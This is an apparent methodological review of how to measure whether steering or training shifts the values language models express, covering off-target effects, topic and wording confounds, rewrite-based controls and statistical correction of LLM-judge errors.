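On average, tradition rose by 0.78, self-direction by 0.65 and benevolence by 0.64. Conformity fell by 0.99, universalism by 0.53 and power by 0.38. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

A value's opponents can't fully explain its score in the conflicts. Benevolence and universalism both faced power and achievement, but benevolence's score rose while universalism's fell. Tradition and conformity also had the same opponents as each other, and their scores moved in opposite directions.

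However, the two tests differ in more than concreteness. One questionnaire item describes a person who finds it important to be devout. A model comparing that person with its own operating principles has an obvious reason to give a low rating, regardless of what it would advise a family arguing about a custom. This could explain some of tradition's rise. The ten shifts must also add up to zero, so a value can fall simply because others rose. The questionnaire is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much a conflict strengthens or weakens a value.

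### An instruction for an unrelated value

Abbo and Belpaeme's value prompt names benevolence, but it also tells the model that its responses "are based on a specific value". That phrase alone might make the responses more earnest, and the detector might count some of the earnestness as benevolence. We can rule this out by comparing the responses with those from a prompt that has the same wording but names a different value, but not by comparing them with those from the generic prompt.

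*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) used this kind of control. The researchers added the name of a value to questionnaire items and checked whether the relevant value changed the answers more than unrelated values did. The unrelated values had more influence, so they concluded that they couldn't steer the models to these values. If they had compared the answers only with the default answers, they could have mistaken the effect of adding any value word for successful steering.

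This result may not apply to newer models or fuller instructions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose every decision follows from one supreme value, and gave them its definition. The named value ranked first among the ten in all 20 cases, although in two it had already ranked first before the instruction. A general rise in value-laden language would have raised all ten values without changing their order, so these models evidently responded to the particular value named.

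If the target is benevolence, security and self-direction would be better choices for the unrelated value than universalism or power. Each is about a quarter of the way round the circle from benevolence, so the theory predicts little effect from either. Universalism is next to benevolence on the circle, and power is opposed to it. Averaging over several unrelated values would make the control depend less on any one of them.

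### What happens to the other values

An off-target table extends this control to every value. Each row is a steered value, each column is a measured value, and each cell gives the change from the baseline. The diagonal contains the steering gains, and the other cells contain the off-target changes. Abbo and Belpaeme left effects on other values to future work, but they already had responses to all ten value prompts, so they would only have to run the detector again for the other nine values to fill in the table.

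Schwartz's circle predicts that steering towards benevolence will also raise universalism and, to a lesser extent, tradition and conformity. It should lower achievement and power, which are on the other side. Here are two invented versions of the benevolence row, in percentage points:

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Tradition | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern the circle predicts | +25 | +10 | +4 | −6 | −8 |
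| General shift | +25 | +9 | +9 | +8 | +9 |

Both prompts have the same steering gain. But a prompt for benevolence should not raise power by 9 points, so the lower row suggests that the model is using more value-laden language of every kind, or that the detector has become more likely to flag its responses.

A row that fits the circle isn't proof of good steering either, because a neighbouring value's score may rise only because the judge confuses that value with the target. Such confusion is a less likely explanation for a drop in an opposed value.

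In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) filled in such a table for 20 values, which gives 380 off-target cells. They steered models by changing their internal activations, and measured how often the model then chose the answer that expresses a value over one that doesn't. Some steering methods, such as contrastive activation addition, start from the average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. Others search directly for a change that makes the model give the desired answer. The two groups of methods steered the target value about equally well, so a test of the target alone would have missed the difference between them. Only the methods based on activation differences produced off-target changes that clearly followed the circle.

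Before comparing the table with the circle, they subtracted the row and column averages, because steering toward some values changes every score a lot and some values are easy to raise. This is sensible for testing the theory, but it removes the shift common to all values. In the invented table, the four off-target changes in the lower row average 8.75, and subtracting that average leaves them close to zero. This could matter in their experiment because the alternative to each value-laden answer was a neutral one, so a model that had simply come to prefer value-laden answers would have gained in every column. Researchers should report the row averages as well.

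*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a judge to compare each steered response with an unsteered one and decide which emphasises a value more. The net steering effect is the steered responses' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the other values, so steering that also raises the other values scores lower. If steered responses win 80% of the time on benevolence, the target, and 75% on the others, the net effect is only 5 points. However, averaging the other values can hide opposite changes. Win rates of 70% on universalism and 30% on power average 50%, the same as if steering had affected neither.

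*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the rise in a non-target value and counts any fall as zero. Random error therefore produces measured leakage even when steering has no side effects, because only upward errors count. If errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, measured leakage averages about 2 points.

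They also divide a value's leakage by the gain from steering towards that value directly. If steering towards achievement raises power by 10 points, and steering towards power raises it by 20, the normalised leakage is 0.5. A method with the same 10 points of leakage, but which raises power by 40 when steering towards it, gets 0.25. Yang and colleagues report much lower leakage for their own method than for an earlier one, but their method also achieved larger direct gains, so some of the reduction may come from dividing by a larger number. Comparing the leakage in points, before the division, would show how much.

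Off-target changes can also depend on how strongly the researcher steers the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports each change as a slope, which measures how fast one behaviour changes as the steering of another gets stronger. The researchers first measured how far they could steer before the text degraded, since a garbled response can stop expressing a value without expressing its opposite. A slope uses several steering strengths, so it depends less on one arbitrary setting than a single comparison does.

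### Before and after training

When a researcher trains a model towards a value, the obvious baseline is the same model before training. Bhatia and colleagues define the drift magnitude as the change in the average probability of a stance on a topic between two points in training:

$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

The study estimated each probability from five open-ended answers to each of 50 questions per topic. It also measured drift time, the fraction of training that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest point. When Llama 3 was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 9% of the training steps.

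WildChat wasn't assembled to teach values, but training on it still changed the model, so before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A researcher who trained a model on benevolent conversations and compared it only with the original could attribute to benevolence changes that any conversations would have caused. A second copy trained on the same amount of ordinary conversation would serve as a control, as the generic prompt does.

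A model without such training may also fail to answer questions at all. Bhatia and colleagues had to add "Response:" to their questions to get answers from these models. Some of the early drift may therefore come from learning to answer questions rather than from a change of stance.

The result also depends on which earlier version of the model the researcher uses as the baseline. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation, a later stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, did little to change the stances that earlier training had set. They measured drift from the model produced by that earlier training, so a final model could differ greatly from the original and still show little drift at this stage. Whether the change was small is also debatable, because one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, which isn't negligible. That is more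 than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that they attribute to earlier training on Alpaca, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the topics differ.

Their best-controlled comparison resembles a comparison with the opposite instruction. For each of 9,453 prompts, they generated one response supporting immigration and one opposing it, then trained one copy of the model to prefer the supporting responses and another to prefer the opposing ones. Both copies learned from the same texts, so a difference between them can't come from the topics or wording of the training data. With DPO, the first copy became much more supportive of immigration, by 0.53, while the second moved only partway towards opposition. With PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model, support changed by 0.00 and −0.02. If they had tried only PPO, they might have concluded that the preferences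 in the data hardly matter.

Training can also change how a model reacts to steering. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after training to follow instructions. Both versions responded to supporting and opposing roles in the expected order. But when a prompt demanded an immediate choice under high stakes, the relative priority of hedonism rose by 0.30 in the earlier version and fell by 0.96 in the later one. This pattern may not be general, since they compared only one pair of models. Still, a researcher who trains a model should measure its default and steered responses again, because earlier steering gains may no longer hold.

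## How can a change of values be told from a change of topic or wording?

Suppose steering raises a model's presence rate for benevolence by 15 points. The responses may support benevolence more often, but other changes could also raise the score. The model may have shifted to a topic that often appears with benevolence, such as family. It may name the value more often without recommending anything kinder. Or its responses may have become longer, warmer or more explicit, which makes the same support easier to detect.

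For example, a steered model might answer the question about the neighbour with "Kindness and benevolence are the heart of any community, and she is lucky to have someone who cares. Only you can decide what's right." Many detectors would flag this reply as expressing benevolence, but it doesn't recommend helping the neighbour with her shopping.

### A change of topic

The table describes an invented detector for benevolence. Each cell gives the share of texts that it flags.

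| | Supports benevolence | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| About family | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| About work | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If half the texts on each topic support benevolence, the detector flags 75% of family texts and 45% of work texts. Now suppose steering moves half of all responses from work to family and changes nothing else. The presence rate rises by

$$0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.45) = 0.15,$$

or 15 points, although exactly as many responses support benevolence as before. If every response had stayed on work, the supportive share would have had to go from 50% to 80% to produce the same rise.

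Comparing responses within each topic separates the two effects. Suppose three quarters of the default responses are about work but only one quarter of the steered ones, and steering also raises the supportive share from 50% to 70% on both topics. The presence rate goes from 52.5% to 74.5%, a rise of 22 points. Within topics it rises by only 10 points for work and 6 for family, or 8 on average, and the other 14 points come from the change of topic. (The average is 9 with the default mix of topics and 7 with the steered mix, so the researcher should say how much weight each topic gets.)

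Comparing scores within each topic only works if both conditions include enough responses on that topic. Broad topic labels can also hide changes of topic. A move from inheritance disputes to looking after a sick child would stay within "family" but could still raise the score.

Texts on the same topic can support a value or oppose it. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes earlier research that labelled which values appeared in Reddit posts and whether the posts supported or opposed them. Posts in communities such as r/Vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy strongly opposed conformity. If a model steered towards conformity began to discuss vegans and monarchists, a detector that relies on topic could report success whether the model supported conformity or opposed it.

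### Naming a value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values that models express by default with those they express when instructed to in a system prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response expressed the target value, and instructed it to consider intent, actions and attitudes, not just phrases such as "I value".

Three people labelled 300 items to check the judge, and the judge agreed with them 91.5% of the time. Agreement ranged from 85% for self-direction to 98% for universalism. The paper's kappa of 0.75 measures how well the three people agreed with each other.

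These results show that the judge usually reaches the same verdict as people, but not that it relies on more than value words. If most texts that name a value also support it, a judge that relied only on those words would also do well on this test. A direct test would need texts like the reply about kindness and community, which names benevolence but recommends nothing.

Judges also agreed less when they had to choose which of two responses expressed a value more strongly, or declare a tie. When Han and colleagues repeated one such experiment with three other judges, the kappa between judges was only about 0.44, though the overall trends stayed the same.

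Value prompts also made the text less varied. Han and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same 26,334 queries with and without a value prompt:

| | No value prompt | Value prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Different two-token sequences, as a share of all | 0.439 | 0.418 |
| Different three-token sequences, as a share of all | 0.792 | 0.759 |
| Entropy of two-token sequences | 17.40 | 16.68 |
| Variation in meaning (spread of embeddings) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
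| Average length | 120.2 | 119.5 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the wording is, and embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The differences are small but all go the same way, and length can't explain them because it hardly changed. (The paper also gives a length-adjusted measure of variety, 0.887 without the prompt and 0.313 with it. That gap is hard to reconcile with the other rows, since adjusting for length should make little difference here.)

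A related experiment by Han and colleagues suggests which words the model repeats. They steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, taken either from default responses or from responses to value prompts. Frequent words for achievement included "work", "project" and "high" when the vector came from default responses, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" when it came from prompted responses. A detector that relies on words like those in the second list would overstate how much more a prompted model supports achievement.

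Part of a value prompt's effect doesn't depend on which value it names. Han and colleagues subtracted the default vector from the prompted vector for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the ten differences pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.48, where 1 means the same direction). They attribute this shared part to compliance with instructions. A prompt that names an unrelated value should produce much of the same effect, which is another reason to use one as a baseline.

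### Explicitness and the judge's threshold

Wu and Piper's results in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) suggest how much explicitness can matter, although they didn't steer models towards any value. They collected 588 morals that people in 14 countries had written for summaries of novels, and 392 that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for the same summaries. The same two models judged which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. The table gives the share of morals in which the judge found none of the ten values.

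| Judge | Human morals | Model-written morals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% | 33.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% | 4.7 points |

(One moral out of 392 would be 0.3%, so the 0.1% must be slightly wrong, but it is evidently close to zero.)

The two judges gave the same yes-or-no label 85.3% of the time and ranked the values by frequency in much the same order. Wu and Piper therefore suggest that the judges differ mainly in their threshold, with Gemini labeling a value as present on weaker evidence than GPT-4o.

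A difference in threshold explains why the two rows of the table differ, but not why each judge found more values in the model-written morals. That could be because those morals state their values more explicitly. For example, one of GPT-4o's morals was "Selfless love and willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival", which even a strict judge would accept as benevolence. If people tend to leave the value implicit, a strict judge will miss it in many of their morals, while a lenient judge will find it in nearly all of them, so the model-written morals can score only slightly higher with the lenient judge.

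A steered model that went from writing like these people to writing like these models would therefore gain 33 points with one judge and 5 with the other, but neither figure would measure how much its values had changed.

Explicitness probably explains only part of the gap. Two people summed up a Korean novel as "Fate takes strange paths" and "Fate always finds you". Both morals are explicit, but neither expresses any of Schwartz's values. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like model-written ones, which may have widened the gap. They warn against treating the labels as ground truth and suggest human annotation would make such findings more robust.

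In a steering study, a researcher can test for a change in explicitness by having the judge give graded scores and computing the gain at several thresholds. If the gain appears only at strict thresholds, the model may be expressing the same support more openly or more strongly. A gain at a lenient threshold is better evidence of new support, but it can appear only if some default responses fall below that threshold.

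### Matching queries, length and vocabulary

The simplest control is to give the model identical queries in both conditions, as Abbo and Belpaeme did and as Kim and colleagues did. This rules out differences in what users asked, but the model can still change the subject. If a user asks how to spend a free Saturday, the model might suggest finishing a report before steering and visiting a grandmother after it.

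Han and colleagues give one sample response that expresses achievement, to the query "How can I increase my salary?", and one that doesn't, to a query about how to stop tying one's self-worth to productivity. Both responses give the user what they asked for, so much of the difference in achievement comes from the queries. Han and colleagues used the same queries with and without a value prompt, but they computed each vector by comparing responses that expressed the value with responses that didn't. Those two groups can answer different queries, so the vectors may partly represent topics.

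Length matters because a longer response gives the detector more chances to find something. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of triggering the detector, independently of the others. The detector then flags 41% of five-sentence responses and 65% of ten-sentence responses. A researcher can ask for the same length in both prompts, or compare only responses of similar length. Cutting long responses short is riskier because it may remove the recommendation, which often comes at the end. Even at equal length, a steered response may devote more sentences to the value, and the researcher has to decide whether that counts as stronger expression or just repetition.

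Masking means replacing words such as "benevolence", "kind" and "caring" with a neutral marker before the detector scores the response. If the steering gain mostly disappears, the detector was relying on those words. Any gain that remains must come from other evidence, which could still be a change of topic or a synonym the researcher forgot to mask. Masking can also remove real evidence of the value. "Help her with the shopping" loses most of its meaning without "help", so it's safer to mask the names of values than ordinary verbs.

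Han and colleagues applied the same idea to the prompt instead of the response. They wrote prompts that describe behaviour without naming the value or using its usual keywords. In one prompt for achievement, they told the model that it tends to "seek out difficult tasks" and set itself demanding objectives. They then extracted vectors from the responses and steered the model with them. When the vectors came from the original prompts, 28.0% of two-token sequences in the steered text were distinct. With the implicit prompts, 34.8% were distinct, about the same as the 34.6% for vectors from default responses.

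Han and colleagues call this a slight recovery and conclude that prompting narrows the vocabulary even without keywords. But the implicit prompts also closed 78% of the gap on the length-adjusted measure and 61% on entropy, so naming the value seems to cause most of the lost variety. Another measure, of how widely a vector spreads probability over the vocabulary, supports their conclusion better. It rose only from 0.141 to 0.159, compared with 0.313 for the default vectors.

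In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a story that expresses curiosity without using the word, in which children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it. They trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for abstract descriptions of a value. In all six models tested, these classifiers also detected the value in concrete stories. A good detector should therefore still work on most masked responses.

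### Rewriting the responses

If we rewrite the helping reply in a formal style, a benevolence detector should give it the same score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) states this as a general criterion:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score and $T$ is a rewrite that changes the style of a text $x$, such as its tone or confidence, but keeps its facts and logic. If the average score changes after the rewrite, the judge is responding to style.

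Changing only the style is difficult. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a model to make minimal edits that preserve the content as far as possible, but such rewrites can change more than intended. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses answers that GPT-4 had rewritten to add formatting or references, and notes that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the original answers.

*BiasScope* (2026) sets stricter rules. The rewriter must keep roughly the same length, unless length is the bias under study, and repeat the final conclusion word for word. But the rewriter may freely change the reasoning, which is too loose for studying values. In Kim and colleagues' study, Qwen3 donated to charity on the grounds that the people close to it ought to suffer. A rewrite that changed only the reasons in this way would keep the conclusion but greatly change how benevolent the response is.

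In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether changes of wording affect models' moral ratings when the moral content stays the same. They took 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication, and wrote versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. The errors hardly affected the models' moral ratings. In the three models they examined most closely, these ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with people's moral ratings and at no more than 0.05 with people's grammar ratings. This is encouraging for value detectors, at least with regard to grammar.

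But in many open models, ratings of grammar depended on morality, whereas people's ratings of the two were almost unrelated. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water projects. Cho and colleagues found a similar problem with prices. When they added an object, such as a watch, to the sentences, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value followed the morality of the action (0.73) more closely than the price of the object (0.24).

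A judge used to check that two rewrites are equally well written may therefore mark the selfish version down for its content. Having people do this check would be safer.

The opposite kind of rewrite changes the stance and keeps the topic. For example, we could turn "Tell her yes, and get her list on Fridays" into "Tell her no, and give her the number of a delivery service". Both replies concern the neighbour's shopping, so a detector that goes by topic would flag both. In the two-by-two table, the detector flags 70% of supportive work texts and 20% of the others, so it responds to stance, but less for family texts. This test shows only what the detector responds to, not what steering changed.

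### Rewriting twice

Rewriting a text can introduce unintended changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to cancel them out. The method was developed for reward models, which score the quality of responses during training, but any detector that gives a text a numerical score can be used instead.

Let $D$ be the detector's score and $y$ a response that supports benevolence.

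1. A model rewrites $y$ so that it no longer supports benevolence, and changes nothing else. Call the result $y'$.
2. The model rewrites $y'$ so that it supports benevolence again. Call this $y''$.
3. The researcher computes $D(y'') - D(y')$ and averages it over many responses.

If the original response doesn't support benevolence, the rewrites go in the opposite order, but the researcher still subtracts the unsupportive version's score from the supportive version's. The original response isn't part of the calculation, so if the rewriter always corrects typos or polishes the text, both versions have the same improvement and it cancels out.

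Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should not affect a review's score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

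Another test is closer to value detection because it used an ordinary sentiment classifier. Reber and colleagues chose the reviews so that long ones tended to be positive. Comparing long reviews with short ones made length seem to affect the classifier, but rewriting the reviews twice gave an estimated effect close to zero, however strong they made the association.

In a steering study, the same method could estimate how much explicitness affects the detector. Suppose making a response more explicit raises the chance that the detector will flag it by 12 percentage points, and steering raises the share of explicit responses by 50 points. If explicitness has the same effect in steered and default responses, it accounts for about 6 points of the increase in flagged responses.

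The proof that RATE works rests on two assumptions, one of which is that a rewrite's unintended changes don't depend on its direction. This assumption may well fail when the rewrite changes a value. A model with safety training might soften a reply or add a disclaimer when asked to make the reply selfish, which it wouldn't do when asked to make one kind.

The other assumption is that unintended changes affect the score equally for supportive and unsupportive texts. This fails in the two-by-two table, where changing the topic from work to family adds 20 points for supportive texts and 40 for unsupportive ones. Suppose all the original responses are about work, and the rewriter accidentally changes the topic to family in half of them, whether it is writing the supportive or the unsupportive version. The detector would flag 80% of the supportive versions and 40% of the unsupportive ones. RATE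 would therefore estimate the effect of stance at 40 points, but the true effect for work texts is 50.

Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read a sample. They don't find rewrites hard to judge for sentiment and similar attributes. Explicitness could be harder, because "You should help her" is both more explicit and more supportive than "I suppose you could help her". Cost is less of an obstacle, since rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost roughly $60.

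### Forced choices

Researchers can focus on a model's decision instead of its wording by using scenarios that force a choice between two values, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues do. If a user can either do a neighbour's shopping or work towards a promotion, the researcher can score which one the model recommends and ignore how warmly it words the recommendation.

The experiments in *BACH-V* suggest that a model's choices should be scored separately from its understanding of a value. When Zhang, Kang and colleagues steered models through their activations, the models' choices between concrete actions and their judgments of whether an event related to a value changed, but their interpretation of abstract descriptions of the value did not. A test of interpretation alone could therefore miss a real effect on decisions. The change in judgments is also a good reason not to use a steered model as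 its own judge.

Dilemmas help to detect a change of values only if the researcher scores the decision. Han and colleagues used 2,973 dilemmas, but their judge compared whole responses and chose the one that expressed the value more strongly. In one dilemma, a team leader named Emily must decide whether to ask Jake to work extra hours while he has problems at home. The default response suggested flexible hours, sharing out his work and, if possible, a later deadline. The steered response said that Emily should not ask Jake to work extra hours, then gave similar advice in a list. Han and colleagues describe it as more structured and emphatic. A judge could reasonably decide that it expresses the value more strongly, even though Jake would be about equally well off with either response.

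If the model can answer only "A" or "B", its wording can't affect the measurement. But the answer gives no reasons, so a model that chooses to help a neighbour because it wants to impress its boss looks the same as one that cares about the neighbour. These answers also can't show how the model expresses benevolence in ordinary advice, where users rarely offer two options.

### When the topic is part of the value

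Sometimes a change of topic is the effect the researcher wants. Suppose a user asks what to do with a bonus. If the default response compares savings accounts and the steered one suggests paying for a parent's hearing aid, the topic has changed because the steered response takes someone else's needs into account. Comparing only responses on the same topic would remove this effect.

A change of topic is stronger evidence of a change of values when the query left the topic open. A user who asks how to spend a bonus could be given many different suggestions, so the ones the model makes are evidence of the values its outputs express. A user who asks how to format a spreadsheet has already chosen the topic, and a reply about the importance of family is a digression. The reply should also give some weight to someone's interests. A history of family holidays, for example, is about family but doesn't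 give weight to any family member's interests.

Yeste and Rosso note that recognising values requires finer distinctions than recognising topic or sentiment, but topic and value can be hard to separate even inside a model. Han and colleagues found that some neurons associated with achievement by default respond to mentions of personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even when the text doesn't name the value. These are topics, but they are also a large part of achievement in practice.

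Researchers can therefore report both the total gain and the gain within topics. The total is more relevant to someone who wants a model to bring up other people's needs unprompted, while the gain within topics is more relevant to someone who wants kinder advice about work.

### Optimising a prompt against the score

All of these problems get worse when a program searches for the prompt with the highest score, as Abbo and Belpaeme suggest. A person who writes a single prompt might change the topic by accident, but a program that tries thousands of prompts will tend to keep whatever raises the score, even if it is unrelated to the value.

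Suppose the search uses the detector in the two-by-two table to compare two prompts. The first keeps every response on work and makes all of them support benevolence, and it scores 70%. The second moves every response to family and leaves half of them unsupportive of benevolence, but it scores 75%, so the search would choose it.

A search could also reward responses that name the value in every paragraph, run on for longer or sound more certain. Instructing the judge to ignore "I value" may block the crudest of these responses, but a search can find wordings that nobody thought to exclude. Human judges might not solve this problem. In Wu and Piper's survey, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, possibly because GPT-4o's were fluent and polished.

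Adding controls to the score, such as scoring each topic separately and masking the names of values, removes some of the reward for changing topic or wording instead of values. But the search will then also favor prompts that exploit gaps in the controls, such as synonyms missing from the mask. The researcher should therefore keep some checks out of the search, including a different judge, new queries and a sample of responses for people to label. If the winning prompt beats an ordinary one by 20 points on the search score but only 3 on these checks, most of its advantage probably came from exploiting the detector.

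## How large must a measured gain be before it counts?

A detector that makes mistakes will report gains even where nothing has changed. Suppose the same 300 of 1,000 items express benevolence before and after steering. The detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and its mistakes before and after steering are independent. An item that expresses benevolence looks like a gain if the detector misses it before steering (probability 0.1) and detects it afterwards (0.9). An item that doesn't express benevolence looks like a gain if the detector correctly reports none before steering (0.8) but wrongly reports some afterwards (0.2).

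| | 300 items with the value | 700 items without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 27 | 112 | 139 |
| Loss | 27 | 112 | 139 |
| Retain | 243 | 28 | 271 |
| Neutral | 3 | 448 | 451 |

The gain count is 139, but the true number of gains is zero. The false losses cancel the false gains, so the presence rate does not change. A gain count therefore means little unless the researcher compares it with the number of losses or, as the excess gain does, with the number of gains under a generic prompt.

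In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent. Abbo and Belpaeme labelled texts from before and after the response, and these shared a turn, so their detector probably made some of the same mistakes on both. That would produce fewer false gains than in this example.

### Correcting a presence rate

The detector in the example finds benevolence in 271 + 139 = 410 items, a presence rate of 41% where the true rate is 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The observed rate $p$ is made up of correct flags on texts with the value and false flags on texts without it. If $\theta$ is the true rate,

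$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1},$$

which in the example is (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 0.30.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect detector. It is 0 for a detector that flags texts with and without the value equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from such a detector's output. The correction can also give impossible answers. Here, an observed rate of 15% would become −7%, which would suggest that the specificity is higher than 0.8 or that the sample was unlucky.

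If the error rates are the same in both conditions, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$p_{\text{steered}} - p_{\text{default}} = J \times (\theta_{\text{steered}} - \theta_{\text{default}}).$$

A true rise from 30% to 50% is therefore measured as a rise from 41% to 55%, or 14 points instead of 20. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how further training shifts a model's tendencies, Kaplan (2026) argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change. If nothing has changed, the measured difference will indeed be zero on average, but a real change will still look smaller than it is.

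### When steering changes the error rates

Unequal error rates are more dangerous. An earlier example showed a rise in sensitivity creating a false gain, and a fall in specificity can do the same. Suppose steering makes every response warmer, and the detector often mistakes warmth for benevolence. Its specificity is 0.8 on default responses but only 0.5 on steered ones. If 30% of responses express benevolence in both conditions, the observed rate for the steered ones is

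$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

The detector shows a gain of 21 points, from 41% to 62%, and the true gain is zero.

If the researcher measured the detector's errors only on default responses, correcting the rates increases the false gain from 21 points to 30, because the formula turns 62% into (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 60%. With the correct specificity, 0.5, the formula gives the true rate of 30%.

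Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded its actual 4.8-point lead. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared error rates were wrong for both models.

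Those were two different models, and the judge was checking facts. Two conditions of one model may differ less, but steering can still change the wording enough to alter a detector's error rates.

Lee and colleagues point out that their correction remains valid when the true rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the test set. This is useful for steering, which is meant to change the true rate. But the correction requires the detector's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets, which is another reason to validate the detector on human-labelled samples from each condition.

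This is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had six models score 860 essays by students learning English, and averaged their scores. The combined judge reached a kappa of 0.66 with trained raters on a random sample. Its scores differed between the four essay topics with a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that differences this large would almost never arise by chance if the topics were equal. The trained raters' own scores for all the essays showed no evidence of a difference, with a p-value of 0.47. The judge had scored essays about being busy too high and those about distance learning slightly too low. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges giving yes-or-no labels, even a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could produce a false-positive rate of about 37%, instead of the 5% that researchers usually aim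 for.

Collecting more automatic labels doesn't help with this. It narrows the interval around the wrong number.

### How a few human labels correct many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the detector's average error directly, without needing its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the detector labels 1,000 steered responses and flags 62% of them. People label a random 200 steered responses and find benevolence in 33%, while the detector flags 65% of the same 200. The detector therefore overstates the rate by 32 points, so the estimate for steered responses is 62 − 32, or 30%. The researcher does the same for the default responses and subtracts that estimate from the steered one to get the gain.

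We can write the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the rate people found in the sample, the two $\hat{p}$ are the detector's rates in the large set and in the sample, and $\lambda$ is 1. The formula starts from the human rate, 33%, and adjusts it for bad luck in the draw. The detector flagged 65% of the sample but only 62% of the large set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too much benevolence. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves, the estimate is right on average for samples of any size, however biased the detector is.

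A later version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ from the data, so a poor detector has less influence. With the error rates above, the best $\lambda$ for the steered responses is about 0.36, and the estimate becomes 31.9%.

How much precision do the automatic labels add? Take the better detector from the start of this section, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a true rate of 30%. People label 200 responses and the detector labels another 1,000. Putting these numbers into the published variance formulas gives the following margins of error at 95% confidence:

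| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++, best $\lambda$ | ±5.1 points |

The classical correction does worse than using the human labels alone, and this isn't unusual. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human labels alone. A judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

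PPI++ does better, though the benefit is modest. Arawjo expresses it as an effective number of human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the total number of responses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the detector's labels and the human labels. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.43, so the 200 human labels are worth about 310. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a value below 0.2 not worth using.

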